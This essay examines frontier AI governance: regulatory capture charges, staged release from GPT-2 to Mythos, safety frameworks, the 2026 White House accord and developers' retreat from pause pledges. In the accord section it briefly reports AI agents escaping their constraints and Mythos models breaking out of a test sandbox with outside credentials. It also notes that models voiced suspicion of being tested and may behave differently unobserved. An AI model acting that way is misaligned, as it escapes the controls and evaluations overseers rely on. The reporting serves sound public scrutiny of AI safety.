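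In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Clark had just published an essay describing AI as "more akin to something grown than something made". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage, for example by winning rules that only established companies can afford to follow. A related charge is that warnings about AI's dangers are good marketing, because a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also telling customers that it is powerful.

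Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He saw a real disagreement about the technology. Sacks expected gradual improvement in a competitive market, while Clark feared that AI might learn to improve itself. Albergotti also quoted the safety commentator Liron Shapira, who agreed that Anthropic's employees were sincere but considered the company hypocritical. Shapira argued that if people this worried about AI are building it, everyone else will feel free to build it too.

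Amodei's January essay answers the charge of regulatory capture more specifically. Two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, exempt companies with annual revenue under $500 million, so they burden Anthropic but not most start-ups. That is a good reply to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush small competitors, but rules can still help one large company against another. If company A is six months ahead of company B, a limit on how fast everyone may advance keeps A ahead, while a ceiling on capability lets B catch up. A leading company that supports only the first kind of rule deserves more suspicion than one that would accept either.

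Sacks had his own interests as a technology investor working for a president who wanted fewer rules, so if self-interest were enough to discredit a warning, it would also discredit his reassurance. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have given similar warnings without running a company that sells frontier models, so commercial motives can't explain all of the concern.

### How to tell a forecast from an excuse

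People can sincerely believe a convenient forecast, and it may also be true. The arrival claim has fairly good support, and it isn't false just because a company profits from it. But people's actions and the rules they support can show how much their position depends on the forecast.

Someone who hurries only because others will should welcome a binding rule that slows everyone. Amodei does fairly well by this standard. He opposed the state-law moratorium in June 2025 and asked for a federal transparency law. By November 2026 he was proposing legislation that would include speed limits for frontier developers. However, Zvi complains that Anthropic had earlier resisted even narrow measures such as SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. Anthropic asked for changes to that bill and eventually said its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

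The case for the moratorium is weaker. State laws generally apply to every company that does business in the state, including foreign ones, and the House bill would have suspended them without replacing them with national rules. Some supporters wanted Congress to write those rules later, and Trump's December order asked officials to draft a national framework. But anyone who objected only to having 50 different standards could have insisted on passing the national one first.

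The conclusion can also go further than the forecast supports. If rivals would build powerful AI "nearly as fast", that may be a reason to keep building, but a company can still wait a few weeks, as Anthropic did when it postponed pretraining. A forecast that China will keep developing AI is a poor reason to suspend a state's hiring-software law for ten years.

A sincere forecaster should also be willing to act on the forecast when it goes against their interests. Anthropic postponed a product it could have sold. The Trump administration, by contrast, agreed in 2025 to let Nvidia sell some advanced AI chips to China, even as it warned that state laws could make America lose its lead. Supporters of the sales argued that they would keep China dependent on American technology. Amodei rejects this argument because he expects China to develop its own chip industry either way and thinks the sales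 only help it in the meantime. His position also suits Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and doesn't sell chips.

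## Who sets the norms of responsible AI development, and how?

A developer willing to wait still has to decide which dangers justify waiting, and for how long. Until recently no law governed these decisions, so AI companies mostly made them themselves, under pressure from their staff, their rivals, the public and governments. Companies now follow some of the resulting norms routinely, but others are written down and little followed.

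### How a norm spreads

The best-known account of how norms spread, Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), is about countries rather than companies. It describes a life cycle that begins with committed promoters, called norm entrepreneurs. The Swiss businessman Henry Dunant, for example, saw the aftermath of the Battle of Solferino in 1859 and campaigned for armies to spare the wounded and the people treating them. His efforts led to the Red Cross and the first Geneva Convention.

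Once a norm's promoters have won over enough countries, it reaches a tipping point. Other countries then adopt it quickly, even if few of their own citizens are asking for it, because their leaders want to look legitimate, fit in and be well thought of. Eventually people follow the norm out of habit and stop debating it. Women's suffrage spread this way. After the women's rights convention at Seneca Falls in 1848, campaigners took 82 years to win the vote in twenty countries, but about 48 more followed in the next twenty years.

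Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively put a norm's tipping point at about a third of all countries, as long as these include the ones that matter most to its purpose. By May 1997, 60 countries supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines. Britain and France, which both made mines, backed it that summer, and more than 120 countries signed the treaty in December.

Many norms never get that far. Some of the people who campaigned successfully against slavery and for women's votes also campaigned against alcohol, with much less success. Finnemore and Sikkink report that norms tend to spread more easily if they are clear and specific, and if they protect innocent people from physical harm with an obvious cause. AI safety norms would protect innocent people, but the worst harms are still hypothetical and experts disagree about their causes.

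The tipping point also means less in frontier AI because there are so few developers. Two of the five main American companies would already be more than a third. But a single company that ignores a norm may be enough to defeat its purpose. Each country that gives up land mines makes some fields safer, even though the United States never joined the ban. If four AI developers refuse to release a model that can design a deadly virus and the fifth releases one, their refusal achieves little. For the most dangerous capabilities, every company able to build them has to follow the norm, or a government has to deal with those that don't.

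One sign that a norm exists is that people feel they must justify breaking it. American officials kept defending their use of land mines in South Korea, which they would have had little reason to do if nobody had objected to mines.

### Staged release, from GPT-2 to Mythos

The norm among AI researchers in early 2019 was to publish their work in full, so OpenAI had to explain why it was withholding the three larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. In February it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November.

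Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explain that the nine months let OpenAI study each version before releasing a larger one. They also hoped the public would learn to be more suspicious of what it read. Four outside organisations studied the model under agreements with OpenAI. One of them, a centre on terrorism, looked at how extremists might use it.

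OpenAI watched online forums and found people discussing misuse but almost nobody attempting it. The discussion, much of which seemed to come from news coverage of the original warning, had declined by May. This evidence does not show whether the delay prevented harm or the fears were exaggerated. OpenAI also had limited control over the delay. Students at Brown University built and published a similar model, partly to show that they could. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also built one but decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers. Norm entrepreneurs hope to encourage this kind of restraint through persuasion.

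Other companies and institutes imitated OpenAI's caution, but staged release remained voluntary and was sometimes easily undone. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but someone leaked its parameters 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had increased so much. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of software flaws unknown to the software's makers. The company gave it to selected partners, including Apple and Nvidia, so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. It also planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first. The programmer Simon Willison, who was not among the partners, found the risks credible and called the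 wait a reasonable trade-off.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, less than three months after it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, but Fable passed risky requests to an older, weaker model. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* reports that Anthropic had deliberately made these safeguards oversensitive, but that they interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions on average. By November, early testing showed about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considered the safeguards just as robust.

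OpenAI released GPT-2 to the public in stages, one model size at a time. Its research partners could study larger versions early, but everyone else received each version at the same time, and OpenAI could not withdraw a version once it was public. Anthropic releases its Mythos models to some users before others and runs them on computers it controls, so it can watch for misuse and withdraw access. The US government can also use this control to restrict access. In June 2026 export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5, and it later restored access for some US organisations with the government's approval, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

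Releasing a model to selected users first gives the developer a new kind of power, since it chooses who can find and repair flaws first. A large company with a famous product is a more obvious partner than a small hospital with old software. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral board to decide who gets early access. A board would also protect auditors, who might otherwise fear losing access if they published embarrassing results. Anthropic has widened access to about 150 more organisations, and later to security and biomedical researchers through dedicated programmes, but it does the vetting itself.

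### Inside a frontier safety framework

A developer's frontier safety framework is meant to settle in advance which models are dangerous enough to hold back. It sets capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or stop. Anthropic's rules on chemical and biological weapons are an example.

Anthropic has two thresholds for these weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training make known kinds of weapons. The higher one covers help with making new kinds, which could be far more destructive.

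In 2025, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4 had reached the lower threshold by having people spend up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Some had only ordinary internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The plans scored 25% on average without Claude and 63% with Opus 4. The trial didn't prove that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, because it tested only whether people could write a good plan, not whether they could carry it out. But Anthropic could no longer rule it out, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

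These safeguards included tighter security against theft of the model's parameters, as well as classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. In Fable 5.2, the classifiers block most biology research tasks and the older Opus 5 answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

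Under the rules in force in 2025, Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, Jared Kaplan, made the final decision and had to inform the board before going ahead. In November 2026 the company judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

A written threshold commits a company before it knows how much money a model could make. Without one, managers who want to release a model can always decide that its dangers are a little more tolerable than they had thought. But the same company writes the threshold, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and decides whether to release the model. Outsiders provide some check. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. They could warn Anthropic or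 criticise it in public, but they could not stop the release.

### From one company's policy to a common practice

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, drawing on ideas from researchers at what is now METR. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. President Joe Biden had already collected broader promises from seven companies in July 2023. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

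A few days later, the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 companies had promised to publish frameworks. The group included China's Zhipu AI and companies from France, Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to define the risks they would find intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. By March 2025, METR had counted 12 companies with published policies.

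This looks very much like Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle. Promoters had an idea, a few leading companies adopted it, and governments held a meeting where other companies could publicly join and would have been conspicuous if they hadn't. Part of the practice has since become law in California, where SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish frameworks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a similar measure.

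Letting each company write its own thresholds made it easier to move quickly. The norm that spread in Seoul was to have a framework, with little specified about how strict it should be. A company satisfies that norm equally well whether its threshold is too high to reach for years or low enough to delay its next product.

Testing models before release has become a habit, more firmly established than the frameworks themselves. Mowshowitz writes that all the major developers do it, that it would be insane not to, and that the same is now true of testing by outsiders. He complains that the tests don't have "any teeth", because a bad result need not have consequences.

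### Why adopt rules before anyone understands the risks?

Frameworks are often vague, and their thresholds rest on limited evidence. Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that companies should adopt frameworks anyway. He has since joined Anthropic and is married to its president, so he is not a neutral judge of the practice, but his argument does not depend on his neutrality.

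*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) compares AI with older industries. Nuclear regulators can quantify a reactor's risk because they know which accident they are trying to prevent, and drug regulators can measure effects chosen beforehand. For AI help with weapons, there were no past incidents or statistics to study, and good evidence might become available only once models were already dangerous. Mature risk management methods could take decades to develop.

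Some people conclude that AI development should wait for those methods, while others conclude that regulation should wait for them. Karnofsky instead recommends the software industry's practice of publishing a basic version early, finding its flaws and continuing to improve it. He applies this to if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Google DeepMind took this approach when it called its 2024 framework exploratory and said it expected major changes. Karnofsky would like critics to worry less about missing justifications and more about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they left open.

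An early framework has practical value. Anthropic's biology test for Opus 4 was imperfect, but because the company had not waited for a rigorous science of risk, it had staff who knew how to run the test and classifiers ready to switch on.

Revision can also weaken a framework. Developers have loosened promises as well as tightened them, so frequent revision does not prove improvement. A software company that ships a bad update hears from its customers within hours, but a company that loosens a safety rule may notice no difference until something goes badly wrong. Companies will also feel the most pressure to loosen a threshold when one of their models is about to cross it. Karnofsky's approach would be safer if companies had to explain each change publicly and could not relax a threshold while testing a model against it.

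### The race to the top

Amodei's "Race to the Top" is a theory of how one company can act as a norm entrepreneur. Amodei relies mostly on self-interest, whereas Dunant appealed to the consciences of governments. His main example is that rivals take more interest in a safety practice after job candidates choose Anthropic because of it. He has noticed a similar effect with customers and journalists. He also expects competitors to adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and the public to oversee AI companies better once it has seen detailed analyses of the risks.

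Recruitment is a plausible way to influence an industry in which a few researchers can make a large difference. But rivals may get inaccurate information. Mowshowitz points out that candidates want to seem a good fit for Anthropic, so they may praise a practice they care little about, and another company may then overestimate its importance. He thinks the effects are usually good anyway. Recruitment also favours practices that applicants can see. An engineer can easily find out whether a company has published a framework, but not whether its managers take a worrying test result seriously.

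Mowshowitz's more serious objection is that if Anthropic tries to stay ahead to have more influence, its rivals copy its speed along with its safety practices. Amodei himself says the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz sees this as a reason for Anthropic to accept second place or a tie for first.

The history of frameworks gives his view some support. When Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was widely considered the strongest model, and Anthropic was smaller and had a weaker model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind still published frameworks within eight months. In 2026, when Anthropic was a leader, OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators much faster. Two cases are too few to establish how much influence a company gains by leading, but the first shows that a company can have considerable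 influence before it leads.

### Pressure from staff and the public

Employees can also promote norms, because they are hard to replace. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. But a norm that depends on employees' attention can disappear when they turn to other issues. Google dropped the weapons rule in 2025, when far fewer employees protested.

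In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public concern rose sharply. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research and stayed at the company, estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, although he thought current models posed little risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left his company, calling its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

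In his 8 October essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged employees who put safety first to quit. If talented people join Anthropic because of its safety practices, such people should also leave a company that loses its reputation for safety.

The economist Albert Hirschman analysed this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Employees who dislike what an organisation is doing can leave, or stay and object. Managers take objections more seriously from people who might really leave. But those who care most are often the first to go, leaving nobody to object. Suppose 10 of the 100 people who review a company's models are unusually cautious. If all ten resign together and explain why, the company may have to delay a release and answer questions from reporters. If they leave one at a time over two years, the company can replace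 each with somebody less cautious. Bengio's advice is therefore most likely to change a company's behaviour if many people follow it at once. The case for staying is stronger for a single researcher who could still stop a dangerous release from inside.

The public has also become more sceptical. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. Much of the anger is local, with residents objecting to new data centres over rising electricity bills and the strain on land and water. The issue became prominent in both parties during the midterm elections. Politicians can see from such polls that voters want something done, but not what. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a pause, more safety tests, protection for jobs or simply no data centre nearby. That leaves companies and officials much freedom in how to respond, and in September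 they chose to put the industry's norms in writing.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump had lunch at the White House with AI executives. The day before, OpenAI had cancelled the release of its Astra 6.1 model because it failed the company's own safety tests, according to The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026). Over the summer, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped their constraints several times, beginning with a breach of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July.

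The accord came mainly from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that he began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. According to *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026), he sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson, and afterwards he discussed principles with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and circulated a draft. Huang then gathered support among the guests.

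The finished text fits on a page. It sets out four layers: a company's controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both. The controls apply during both training and deployment, with a particular focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*.

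Trump signed the accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, who also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. No Chinese developer took part. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and two executives of the software company Palantir attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times. Microsoft and Amazon had made the voluntary commitments of 2023.

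All five main American frontier developers have endorsed outside audits and board oversight, far more than the third that Finnemore and Sikkink look for. But the norm is not very specific. The accord has no penalties or timetable, according to Stan, and it creates no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened test environment and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 39% of cases, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security. That is a large improvement, but an auditor couldn't tell from the accord whether 3.1% is low enough to satisfy the promise about hacking. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 were also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that they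 were being tested, so they may behave differently outside tests.

AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes two outside experts who disagreed about the accord. The engineer Shri Narayanan thought it balanced regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wanted legal liability and regulation instead. The article also reports that some companies were already taking some of the accord's measures or had promised to.

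Zuckerberg's part in the accord also invites suspicion. According to Semafor, he, Musk and David Sacks persuaded the White House in May to shelve an executive order that would have created some oversight of powerful new models. OpenAI had supported the order. A company that expects new rules has a reason to promote a milder norm first. But Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and its text leaves room for a law. A group determined to prevent a law could have left that out.

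Musk compared the arrangement to companies "grading each other's homework", which he thought much better than grading their own. American nuclear plants have done something similar since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Their operators created an institute that sends teams, including staff from other plants, to inspect and grade each one. The institute announces the grades at a meeting of the chief executives, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums. The legal scholar Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), attributed the institute's success partly to the operators' knowledge that another accident anywhere would damage them all. They also knew that a federal regulator could close a plant.

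The chemical industry had less success with Responsible Care, a voluntary programme it adopted after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India. In a 2000 study, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that its members reduced their pollution more slowly than other companies. At the time, the programme had no effective way to punish members that ignored its rules. The White House accord so far has no penalties or shared grades, which makes it more like Responsible Care than the nuclear institute. Trump has talked of a committee of about ten people to oversee the AI industry. Such a committee could change that if it could inspect companies and publish its findings.

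### Hassabis's standards body

Two months before the accord, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had made a more demanding proposal. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he calls for the United States to create a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The industry pays for FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

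The body Hassabis proposes would set tests, and any model that scored above a certain level would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily share their frontier models with the body for up to 30 days before release. The body would look for dangerous abilities, such as in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. It might update the tests every three months, and it would eventually keep some of them secret so that developers could not train their models to pass. Once the process had proved reliable, every frontier model, including foreign and open-weight ones, would have to pass before deployment in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

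| | White House accord | Hassabis's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the models | Each company's own staff and an outside evaluator | The standards body, with federal agencies |
| Common tests | None yet | Yes, with regular updates |
| Who takes part | Companies that choose to sign | Volunteers at first, later every frontier developer selling in the United States |
| When the checks happen | During training and deployment | Shortly before release |
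| What happens if a model fails | The company promises to fix the problem | The developer could not release it in the United States, once the rules were mandatory |

Sam Altman, Satya Nadella and several prominent investors supported Demis Hassabis' idea for AI standards, according to Peers' *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis already agreed that outsiders should test frontier models before release and that some body should be able to limit access to dangerous ones. Hassabis hoped to have his proposed organisation running before the end of the year and described his talks with the Trump administration as very positive, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

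FINRA oversees thousands of brokerage firms, so no single firm can easily control it. A body for frontier AI would have only a handful of members, which have enormous resources and together employ most of the world's experts. Hassabis wants independent specialists and representatives of open-source developers on the board, which would help keep members from controlling it. Federal involvement would help more, because the government has classified intelligence, weapons experts and secure computers that no company can match, as OpenAI argued in its June proposal for federal rules.

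The proposal would also do little about models that a company uses only internally. By the time a model is reviewed in the last 30 days before release, the developer's staff may have spent months using it to write code and design its successor. The accord is better here because its controls apply during training, although companies apply them to themselves.

Developers outside the United States might not accept an American judge. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* notes that the only incentive Hassabis offers them is access to the American market. That may be enough for a company that sells there, but not for one that publishes an open-weight model for anyone to download. China has called for a global AI organisation open to every country instead of one led by the United States.

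## Do developers keep their voluntary commitments?

Nobody can fine a company for ignoring the White House accord of September 2026, so its value depends on whether AI companies keep their promises. They have made such promises since 2023, and researchers have checked some of them. Companies have mostly kept the promises that require little of them and that outsiders can see, but have done less about those that are demanding or hidden. Several leading developers have also loosened or withdrawn their promises to stop if their models become too dangerous.

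### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies made eight promises to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The promises included testing their models for dangerous behaviour, guarding unreleased parameters against theft, rewarding outsiders who reported flaws, and publishing what their models could and could not do.

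In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the companies had kept these promises by the end of 2024. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed it had taken the step. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

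The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, while those that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were closer to what the first group was already doing.

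Companies did best on commitments that also served their business. All 16 described what their models could do, which customers would want to know anyway. The average score for protecting model parameters was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information about risks with the government.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments. Only one of the eight promises was about public reporting, and a company might guard its parameters well but not describe how, because the details could help a thief. Some signatories also develop few models of their own.

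The method favours the companies in other ways. Fourteen of them got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many only because they made no models that produce either. Meta's work with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because the study did not measure what companies would have done without them.

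In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on aligning superintelligence. In May 2024, just after OpenAI disbanded the team, Fortune cited people familiar with the team who said it had never received anything close to that share. The promise was unusually precise, but outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was keeping it, and the reported shortfall became public only because insiders talked.

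### The frameworks promised at Seoul

Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish one before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies later joined the original 16, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows 12 that published a framework and six that did not. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

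The deadline seems to have helped. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in the week or so before the Paris summit. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft, promised a final version within three months and took about six. But nothing happened to the companies that missed the deadline altogether. Two of them, China's Zhipu (now Z.ai) and France's Mistral, had still not published a framework by June 2026.

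Having a framework also does not guarantee that a developer will follow it. Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about its testing. Google had called the early version experimental, and the Seoul text did not make clear whether a publicly available experimental version counted as a release.

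### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison of companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, using public documents, news reports, test results and a questionnaire that five companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and the institute averaged their grades, counting an A as 4 points and a C as 2.

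| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Seoul promise to publish a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ | Kept |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | Kept |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | Kept |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | F | Kept |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | F | Not kept |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | F | Never signed |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | Draft on time, final version late |
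| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | Never signed |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | Not kept |

The worst grades are in the "existential safety" column, which covers plans for keeping very advanced AI under control. The reviewers also found gaps in the published frameworks. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's safety advisory group. xAI had no procedure linking a dangerous test result to the decision to release a model, so it could cross its own threshold and still release the model.

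The index measures how good a company's practices are, not whether it keeps its promises. DeepSeek got an F but did not break the Seoul commitments, because it never signed them. The institute admits that it cannot verify what companies report and that poor disclosure can look like poor practice. It is also an advocacy group that organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and some of its reviewers are well-known critics of the industry. This could make the grades harsher but is less likely to affect the ranking. The ranking broadly agrees with that of Wang and colleagues, who used different questions and no letter grades. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took the top three places in both.

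The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

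Anthropic made the best-known promise. Its first policy, in 2023, had a system of safety levels that "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The main exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards a global catastrophe.

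Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024, adding that if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". The company would then have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to act. This provision appeared in a note, while the summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the whole document as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

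That 2025 version also contained a smaller retreat. Anthropic narrowed its security standard to no longer require protection against theft by certain sophisticated insiders. The change took effect on 14 May, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model held to the standard. Anthropic may have had good technical reasons, but because it changed the rule days before first applying it, the company will find it hard to convince outsiders that the rule restrained it.

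The most significant update so far, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, came on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0. Previously, Anthropic had committed to pause if it lacked the protections a model's capabilities required. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do from what it will do alone. On its own, it now commits largely to publishing a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, some of which outside experts review.

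Time magazine reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders judged both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to match or exceed its rivals' safety efforts. If a rival is level or ahead, however, Anthropic may now continue development, whereas the old policy would normally have required it to stop until its safeguards were ready. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* summarises this change as the end of Anthropic's commitment not to release potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, keeps an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors.

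Other developers attach similar conditions to their commitments. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

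### Is it reasonable to make safety depend on rivals?

Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The company also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, less careful ones would take the lead, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models.

Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change from inside Anthropic, denied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was a betrayal. He wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. But he conceded that people had easily got the impression that the policy meant "binding ourselves to the mast", and that this was Anthropic's fault.

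A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as conditional on what other companies did, and that Anthropic could have written this plainly if it had been. The documents partly support each side. Since October 2024 the policy had contained an explicit exception for less careful rivals, so Karnofsky is right that it was not unconditional. But the 2023 exception was much narrower, and someone who joined Anthropic that year because of the pledge had good reason to think it was a stronger commitment.

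The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute, said companies that had once made releases conditional on adequate safety measures were now planning to release models "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

A clause that lets a company relax its safeguards because a rival has done so is much easier to defend for misuse than for loss of control. If a rival releases a model that will help anyone design a biological weapon, a terrorist can use that model, so Anthropic prevents little extra harm by keeping strict filters on a model of similar ability. But a rival's carelessness does not reduce the danger of Anthropic's own model escaping its control.

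Conditional promises can help companies cooperate, as in game-theory models where each player is careful if it expects the other to be. For that to work, every company needs to know what the others require and be able to see whether they have done it. But these clauses let the developer judge whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, though it knows little about them and has a financial interest in the answer.

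A company can drop a promise to be careful and still act carefully. Within two months of version 3.0, Anthropic held back Mythos, and in November it postponed pretraining its next model. But its managers could have chosen otherwise. The main purpose of a commitment is to let others predict what a company will do when caution becomes expensive, and employees, investors and rivals lost a way to do that when Anthropic dropped its promise.

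### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

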